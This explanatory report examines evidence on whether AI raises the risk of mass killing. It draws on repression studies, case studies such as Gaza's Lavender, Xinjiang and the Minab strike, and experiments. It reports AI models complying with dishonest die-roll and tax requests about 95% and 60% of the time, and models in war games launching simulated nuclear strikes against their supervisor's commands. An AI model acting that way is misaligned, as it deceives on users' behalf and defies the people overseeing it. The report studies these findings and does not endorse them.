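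Prefectures that bought more AI could still have differed in other ways. The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues did not measure arrests or deaths, so unrest could have fallen because the police detained organisers, frightened people or dealt with their complaints. Their main analysis also leaves out provincial contracts, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily repressed regions.

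They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of new recruits did desk work. This is early evidence for the argument that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for repression. But the evidence concerns patrol officers, and the police still had to make arrests in person.

### Governments that buy surveillance systems

Chinese firms that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import facial recognition from China, partly because their governments want more surveillance and partly because it can come with Chinese development money. Israeli firms have also sold spyware to authoritarian governments, including those of Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan.

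*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) provides the main cross-country evidence that digital repression adds to physical repression rather than replacing it. Using ratings of how far dictatorships rely on censorship, online surveillance and similar tools, the paper found that more digital repression was associated with a lower risk of protest and with more torture and imprisonment. It concluded that dictators use the new tools to make older methods more effective. This is evidence against the hope that surveillance makes repression gentler, but it does not show that the technology caused the torture, because fear of revolt could lead a government to use both.

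This problem would be worse in a study of mass killing. If only the 30 countries that the Early Warning Project flags as high-risk bought surveillance systems, buyers would appear about nine times as likely as other countries to have a mass killing, even if the systems had no effect.

Owning a system also doesn't mean a government will use it against opponents. Lucaccini (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, found that democracies have more capacity for digital repression than closed regimes but generally don't use it, except under illiberal leaders, when they behave much like autocracies. Chae's result for armies also depended on regime type.

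*Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, which tested whether surveillance makes people censor themselves. Because the researcher controlled what participants read, differences between governments that buy surveillance technology and those that don't cannot explain the result. The researcher interprets the result as support for the view that surveillance and repression reinforce each other. The experiment helps explain why protest falls under surveillance, but it is weak evidence about violence, since a government that can silence people by watching them may have less reason to shoot them.

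### Internet shutdowns

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has added more on internet shutdowns than on surveillance. Governments and other groups imposed at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record, according to Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026). The Internet Society (2026) found that India had imposed more than twice as many shutdowns since 2019 as Iraq, which ranked second, and that almost all of India's were regional.

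Access Now, which campaigns against internet shutdowns, describes them as a widely recognised precursor of atrocities. They are so common that their use as a warning is limited. The 52 countries with shutdowns are about 31% of the 168 that the Early Warning Project ranks. Even if every new mass killing began in a country with a shutdown that year, the risk in those countries would be only about three times the average. If half did, it would be about 1.6 times the average.

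Overlaps between shutdowns and violence can also mislead. In Myanmar, 31 shutdowns in 2024 coincided with documented grave abuses, and at least 17 of the junta's shutdowns coincided with airstrikes on civilians, according to the Human Rights Research Center, which cites Access Now. Without a count of abuses in places where the internet stayed on, nobody can tell how much more often abuses happened during shutdowns.

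Nationwide shutdowns are rarer and may be more informative. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that Tanzanian authorities shot and killed thousands of people during a complete shutdown that began around the election of 29 October 2025. The shutdown coincided with the shooting, so it would have given outsiders little warning. The same report says a US-based rights group put the death toll from Iran's unrest of early 2026 above 7,000. Iran also had major shutdowns in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and the Early Warning Project listed no mass killing under way there at the end of 2023.

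Shutdowns also make deaths harder to count. If witnesses cannot send out names and videos, killings in disconnected areas may go unrecorded, and surviving records may lack the detail to show whether the killers chose a particular victim. Gohdes estimated unrecorded killings for this reason. A study that relied only on reported deaths could wrongly conclude that shutdowns save lives.

### Arrests instead of killing, or both

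The evidence that surveillance leads to more arrests is fairly good, especially from China. In Russia, the monitoring group OVD-Info counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 that police made after a protest rather than during it. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* attributes an increase in such arrests to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks, but it had no comparison group.

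There is much less evidence that these arrests replace killing. The best support comes from before the digital age. Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of communist Bulgaria with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. As Bulgaria's security service gathered more detailed information about individuals, it moved from mass repression to surveillance and selective arrests. But detailed information does not always prevent mass killing. Xu also cites Christopher Sullivan's research on Guatemala, where police collected information on activists and used it to break up their organisations. The army nevertheless massacred Maya villagers in the early 1980s.

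Arrests and massacres can occur together because governments often use them against different people. The Syrian regime, for example, killed selectively in some areas while shelling others. Surveillance is therefore better described as adding to repression overall, though its effect on the number of people killed remains unknown.

If surveillance prevents mass killing by preventing protest, the effect is probably small, because protests set off only a quarter of the mass killings in Valentino's study. If facial recognition stopped a quarter of protests everywhere, including a quarter of those that would have led to mass killing, about 6% fewer mass killings would begin. This estimate stretches the Chinese result from small local incidents to national uprisings, and it assumes that the people whose protests failed would not take up arms.

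### What a better test would need

None of these studies measures the onset of mass killing, because there are too few onsets. Perkoski and Chenoweth found mass killings in 23% of the 173 nonviolent campaigns in their data, which cover 59 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, a researcher would need about 165 campaigns against governments with the technology and 165 against governments without it. At the same pace, collecting those 330 campaigns would take more than a century.

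A more practical study would count arrests and smaller massacres, such as the episodes of 25 or more deaths that Butcher and colleagues record, in the same places and months. More arrests and fewer massacres would be evidence that arrests are replacing massacres. Researchers would also need to check whether the link between massacres and mass killing stays the same, because surveillance could prevent many small massacres and still help a government carry out a large one.

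The study would also need the date each system began working, which may be years after the contract, and some evidence of what the police used it for. Countries that buy these systems differ from those that don't, so researchers could look for delays unrelated to politics in the buying country. If a supplier went bankrupt or lost its export licence, for example, governments that had ordered a system but never received it would make a better comparison group than governments that had never wanted one. The delays would have to affect enough countries facing a crisis, because how a government uses a system in quiet years is weak evidence of how it would use it when threatened.

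## Field reports: AI in recent wars and persecutions

Studies of surveillance data compare many places, so they reveal little about how one army or police force used a particular system. That evidence comes from leaked files, interviews with officers, satellite images and UN investigations. UN officials have begun to mention AI when they write about atrocities. The UN Secretary-General's report *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026) lists AI, drones and uncrewed armed vehicles among the technologies changing today's wars, but notes that atrocity crimes have no single cause. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) describes AI, facial recognition and social media as tools that can both enable atrocities and help prevent them. Neither publication tries to estimate how much killing AI has caused.

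Individual cases can't measure how much AI raises the risk of mass killing, because people usually investigate them only after something terrible has happened. Suppose 40 governments face a serious crisis and five commit mass killing. If four of those five used AI, and so did 28 of the other 35, the share is 80% in both groups, and AI use doesn't distinguish the governments that killed from those that didn't. Reporters who looked only at the five could mistake that 80% for a strong link. Secrecy distorts the record too. The Gaza case is well known because officers talked, and the Xinjiang case because someone leaked police files. An army with no leaks could be using similar software unnoticed. Investigators can still learn from a case which tasks AI did and whether the killing depended on them.

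### Gaza

The best-documented use of AI to choose people to kill comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike, and a third, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a listed man entered his family's home. In these accounts, AI helped find people and plan attacks, and aircrews under human command carried out the strikes.

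According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names, found about 90% of them correct, and approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war. After that, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because a tracked phone might have passed to a relative and because the army sometimes defined Hamas membership broadly.

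The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who described using machine learning to find Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. The claim that checks on targets took 20 seconds has weaker support, since it rests on the accounts of anonymous officers and the army has released no records that would confirm or refute it.

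Targeting software almost certainly allowed the Israeli army to bomb faster. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Without such a system, the army would probably have run out of named targets within weeks, as the officers said it had in earlier wars. It could then have slowed down or chosen targets by cruder criteria.

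The short checks were a choice rather than a technical necessity. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A team of 100 analysts could complete the longer checks in roughly 15 eight-hour days.

The rules on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the software. The officers said that commanders allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. For the same list of 1,000 junior militants, a limit of 15 would allow up to 15,000 civilian deaths, while a limit of one would allow up to 1,000.

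In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The army disputed the figures, and some fighters must have died without Israeli intelligence identifying them. But even a perfectly accurate list of militants would not have prevented most of the deaths if the army was willing to strike the homes and neighbourhoods around them.

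Whether Israel's campaign in Gaza was mass killing, in the sense of deliberately killing civilians, is disputed. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide there. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as distorted and false, and the government maintains that it targets Hamas, not civilians. Fewer people would plausibly have been killed without AI, at least in the first months, but nobody has shown how many fewer.

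### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in western China, software helped the police detain very large numbers of people, but investigators have found no killing there on the scale that forecasters count as mass killing. The software, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for the police to investigate.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected police officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance system in Xinjiang. The app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people. The behaviour it treated as suspicious included rarely talking to neighbours, using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year show that the platform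 flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The police sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what officials called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The software and the documents came from different sources and point to the same procedure, so the platform's role in choosing people to detain is about as well established as anything in these cases. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications. Beijing describes the camps as vocational centres to counter extremism and says that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. A 2022 assessment by the UN Human Rights Office, which Beijing dismissed as disinformation, found that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

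Outside researchers commonly estimate that a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims passed through the camps. Former detainees have described torture and deaths in custody, but nobody has a reliable count of the dead. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel of lawyers and academics in London, concluded in 2021 that China had committed genocide through measures to prevent births, but it found no evidence of mass killing.

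Xinjiang alone does not show that better information leads a government to detain people instead of killing them. The region was not at war, and there is no sign that the government was considering a massacre that surveillance then made unnecessary. The platform also targeted people far beyond suspected militants, for ordinary religious and social behaviour, so it did little to spare the innocent.

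The software also did not replace many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese security policy, counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to summer 2017, roughly 13 times the usual number. The software produced many leads that police officers had to follow up. Mass detention would probably have happened without it, though the police would have found it harder to monitor people outside the camps.

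### Myanmar

In Myanmar, AI is suspected of having amplified propaganda against the Rohingya. Facebook used machine learning to rank posts, favouring those likely to provoke a reaction. Before and during the army's 2017 campaign against them, users including monks and military officers spread posts that called the Rohingya vermin or invaders. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the mission, went further, saying social media had played a determining role.

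Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the case against the ranking system in particular. It relies partly on internal company documents that a former employee leaked in 2021, which show that staff knew the system could reward divisive posts. The documents are good evidence of how ranking worked in general, but they don't show how many people in Rakhine State, where the killing took place, saw a given post because of it, or what those people then did.

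After an assessment that it commissioned in 2018, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed that it had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence. It had already removed the accounts of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and other senior officers. It has not accepted that its ranking system caused the killing.

The massacres depended on the army far more than on Facebook. They began after Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts, and soldiers under a chain of command did most of the killing, with help from police and local Buddhist civilians. Violence between Buddhists and Rohingya had killed about 200 people and displaced about 140,000 in 2012, when only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. No study of Myanmar compares villages with and without access to Facebook, as Yanagizawa-Drott did for radio reception in Rwanda.

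Facebook could still have mattered by recruiting civilians or by making the campaign popular and therefore less politically risky. The army evidently thought the platform useful, since the New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a covert propaganda operation there. With the AI systems of 2026, a handful of people could write as much propaganda.

Governments and their supporters already use generative AI for propaganda. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes synthetic voiceovers about French troops in Mali in 2022, AI-generated newsreaders praising Venezuela's government, and invented Americans and "pan-Africanists" endorsing the junta in Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso and Mali have both suffered massacres of civilians, but these campaigns promoted governments and did not call for attacks on a group, and nobody has linked them to a particular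 killing. The article also describes what legal scholars call the "liar's dividend": once people know that AI can fake a video, perpetrators can dismiss a real one as fake. This would make it harder to prove a massacre afterwards, and perhaps harder to persuade foreign governments to act while it is happening.

### El Fasher

The killing in El Fasher in October 2025 may have been the deadliest massacre of recent years, and it needed little or no AI. The Rapid Support Forces had besieged the city for about 18 months, cutting off food, shelling neighbourhoods and building an earth wall around it that trapped people inside. When the army's last garrison withdrew, the besieging fighters went from house to house shooting people and killed others on the roads out.

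The UN Human Rights Office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, at least 4,400 of them inside the city and the rest along the exit routes. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab found clusters of objects the size of human bodies in satellite images, and fighters filmed some of the killings. The group's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, acknowledged that his men had committed violations and promised an investigation, but the group has denied killing civilians on anything like the reported scale.

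A drone strike on a mosque killed more than 70 people at prayer in September 2025, and aerial attacks made it more dangerous for people to leave the city or bring in food. But a remotely piloted drone does not need AI to find its target. The UN and Yale reports describe fighters who identified their victims at close range, by ethnicity, neighbourhood or suspected loyalty to the army.

The killing would therefore almost certainly have been about as large without AI. Foreign weapons mattered much more. Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs in Darfur in 2025 and concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly supplied them. The Emirates deny this.

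The clearest use of AI in El Fasher was in monitoring the attackers. Satellite analysts had warned for more than a year that the city could fall and that a massacre would follow. Software can help them search more images, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect lists such monitoring among AI's benefits. The warnings didn't lead to enough pressure on the Rapid Support Forces or their suppliers to stop the attack.

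### The crackdown in Iran

Two cases come from Iran in 2026, involving different governments and very different kinds of killing. The first began with protests over the economy, which started on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (2026), an independent panel that the Human Rights Council created in 2022. On 8 January the authorities cut almost all internet and phone connections. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, including members of the security forces, while some civil society groups put the number as high as tens of thousands. The shutdown made it impossible to verify these figures.

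In September the UN mission concluded that security forces had killed on a massive scale in every province and arbitrarily detained tens of thousands of people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It found that at least 221 children had died and that many of the violations, including murder, amounted to crimes against humanity. Iranian officials blamed the violence on foreign-backed terrorists. The government had also dismissed the mission's earlier reports, and the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Clarification Note* accused the mission of arranging claims to fit conclusions it had already reached.

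The mission established that the state killed many people, but it didn't attribute the killings to AI. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes beatings, torture and assault rifles fired into crowds. Shooting into a crowd doesn't require a list of names, so the death toll in the streets would very likely have been the same without AI.

Software may have contributed more to the arrests. *Iran protests* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the mission had already criticised online and app-based repression that year. The authorities had an app that approved members of the public could use to report women for not covering their hair, and they had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. So the police could plausibly have used similar tools to find protesters after January, but nobody has published evidence of how many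 of the tens of thousands of arrests depended on them.

*Human rights Council*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of UN findings on Iran, describes the authorities using digital infrastructure both to suppress dissent and to hide how severe the repression was. An internet shutdown does both without AI, and it was probably the government's most useful technology.

### The school in Minab

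The second Iranian case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

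American responsibility is well established, although the US government has not formally accepted it. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them, according to Just Security. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

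The most likely cause is an outdated target file. The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the preliminary military inquiry blamed the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding, which still classed the site as military. Satellite images show that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the record was about ten years out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that those who relied on it failed to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

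AI did play a part in the wider campaign. The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers intelligence, helps choose targets and assigns weapons to them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude. More than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds on average.

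There is no published evidence that AI picked the school. Semafor's sources blamed people who relied on old data. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data software were at fault. It also reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. O'Connor mentions press reports of over-reliance on AI, but the specific failures officials have described are human ones.

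Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officers had repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the sources are right, the software performed better than the people using it. Egypt Independent, which also carried CNN's reporting, quotes an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

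A slower campaign might have given someone time to compare the file with a recent photograph, so speed is the most plausible way that AI contributed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September. But the planners had weeks to prepare the first day's list, and a quick check would have been enough. The same error could have killed the same children in a war planned entirely by hand. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes, without any AI, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and killed 290 people.

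The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The second finding would rule out a stray missile, but it is consistent with the theory that the target file was out of date. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Gabor Rona argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

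Either way, Minab was far too small to count as a mass killing, and there is no evidence that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. It is evidence about error in fast campaigns, which would matter for mass killing if a government that doesn't care about errors adopted the same tools.

Evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate is thin. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time, according to Air Force Times. These figures are old for AI and don't describe the 2026 system. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. But President Trump loosened the rules for strikes there at about the same time, so the increase may have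 had little to do with the software.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence before strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares every target file with current images would have had a good chance of catching the error at Minab if officers had been required to act on its warnings.

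### Whether suppliers can refuse

Companies that build AI could constrain governments by refusing to let them use it for killing or persecution. The clearest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government that reached a crisis just before the Iran war. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified networks. The company barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

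The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not intend to use it for either purpose Anthropic had barred, but that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits.

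Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a government and survive, at least in a country with independent courts, but the refusal did little to limit what the government could do. The order gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, so the military could still use it when the war began the next day. Claude was still part of the Pentagon's targeting platform in June, when Amodei said he did not know what role it had played at Minab, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model on a classified network cannot enforce its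 rules there.

Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike either. One protected Americans from surveillance, but the targets in Minab were foreign. The other required a human to be involved in an attack, and people approved this strike. A limit relevant to mass killing would have to cover a government's treatment of civilians anywhere, including attacks that an officer approves in 20 seconds.

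Google left Project Maven, the programme behind the present system, after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over much of the work. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200 after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An Israeli security official said the decision did no operational damage, and the Guardian's sources expected the unit to move the data to another company.

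A company's refusal constrains a government only if most of the alternatives refuse too. If five companies could each do the job and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 33% of the time. Government pressure would lower that probability further, as the treatment of Anthropic suggests. Suppliers in an authoritarian state may have no real choice. A government with an open-weight model doesn't need a supplier's permission, but it would still need the model to do what it asks and people willing to act on the result.

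## Experiments on whether people and AI systems carry out harmful orders

Researchers can't run experiments on mass killing, but they can give the same harmful order to hundreds of people or AI systems and count how many carry it out. Most of these orders are far milder than an order to shoot villagers, so refusal rates in the experiments can be higher or lower than they would be in a real campaign.

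### Obedience to a person

The usual starting point is Stanley Milgram's study, published in 1963. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University believing they would assist with someone else's experiment. Each sat at a panel of 30 switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told him to shock a man in another room for every wrong answer. The man was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

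Milgram's later variations are more informative about automation. When volunteers had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 30% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When someone else pressed the switches and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. When two people posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only four of 40 continued to 450 volts. A machine that does the killing puts its operators in much the same position as the volunteers who only helped with the test. It also leaves fewer colleagues whose refusal might encourage others to refuse.

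Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's study in 2009 but stopped it at 150 volts to spare the volunteers distress. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so his figures probably overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that the volunteers were obeying orders, and think most continued because they believed in the research. They note that nobody in Burger's study continued after the experimenter said they had no other choice.

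The experiments also lacked much of what keeps a killing unit together. The volunteers had no comrades to let down, nobody had taught them to hate the victim, and they went home within an hour or so. The experiments therefore probably understate participation in an organised unit, even allowing for volunteers who obeyed because they saw through the deception. Browning estimated that 80% to 90% of Reserve Police Battalion 101 took part in the killing, well above the 65% obedience Milgram found.

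### Delegating dishonest work to AI

Milgram tested only people, but Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people with machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using small lies instead of violence. In their basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned one cent per point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

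Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report die rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants did the task | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
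| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. An official could likewise ask a system to reduce the threat in a province without writing an order to kill anyone. This would probably matter more for mid-level officials and officers than for leaders, who in Valentino's account choose mass killing deliberately.

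To test refusal, the researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from AI agents than from humans. In a separate experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income on a tax form, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from AI agents in this experiment, intending them to declare 83% of the income, compared with 85% for human agents.

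Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. On the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

Warnings reduced the cheating but seldom stopped it. On the die rolls, the three newer models still cheated in most cases after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of each user's request, reliably changed this, and a person who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

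Refusing cost a human agent a few cents, while a soldier who refuses may lose his comrades' respect or, in some armies, his life. The study therefore probably overstates how often people would refuse to kill. It probably also overstates how readily commercial AI models would help with killing, because developers train them much harder against violence than against lying about dice. Both errors would exaggerate the difference between people and machines. But a drone's targeting program or a database that matches names is not trained to refuse, so the 95% compliance rate, if anything, underestimates how often such systems would comply.

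Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating helped them do what was already in their interest, since everyone gains if the group succeeds, but the perpetrators of a mass killing share no such interest with their victims.

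### Deference to automated advice

Where people still approve each arrest or strike, their willingness to overrule the software matters as much as what the software does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Describing the adviser as highly competent also affected how far participants deferred to it, whether it was an AI or a human.

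A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to kill. Volunteers decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements with a random adviser would end up right in only 46% of those disagreements, which is worse than tossing a coin.

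Nobody's life depended on the answers in either study, so participants had less reason to think hard than an intelligence officer would. But officers may also have much less time, as the 20-second checks reported from Gaza suggest, and a commander may expect them to approve. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate officers' deference. They also concern mistakes, which matter when a government wants to spare civilians, and provide little evidence about how an officer would respond to orders to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity.

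### War games with language models

If officers tend to follow automated advice, it matters what AI models recommend in a crisis. In an influential early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act for eight invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated US–China crisis could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

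Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. This kind of disobedience would add to the killing, and it had no equivalent in Milgram's and Köbis's experiments.

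In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The models never chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once.

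*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that gave models less room to act on their own. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, which had to pick from fixed options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and no model chose to use them more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

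The models almost never refused. GLM-4.7, which had the most refusals and invalid answers combined, refused only five of 47,570 prompts. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts. An officer who asked the same question twice could get two different recommendations and follow the one he preferred.

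These games simulate war between states, and the models played leaders, not soldiers who receive orders to kill civilians. Payne's games always ended with a winner and no real people died, which probably makes the models look more likely to use nuclear weapons than they would be in a real crisis. The low refusal rate is more relevant to mass killing, because a government would probably present its plans as ordinary security policy.

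### How often AI models refuse

Most commercial models refuse openly criminal requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts that each conflicted with a rule of the laws of war, such as a question about which tactics would best terrorise a local population into submission. Eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 refused 89% (Mistral Large) to 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found hardly any other published work that tested models explicitly against these laws.

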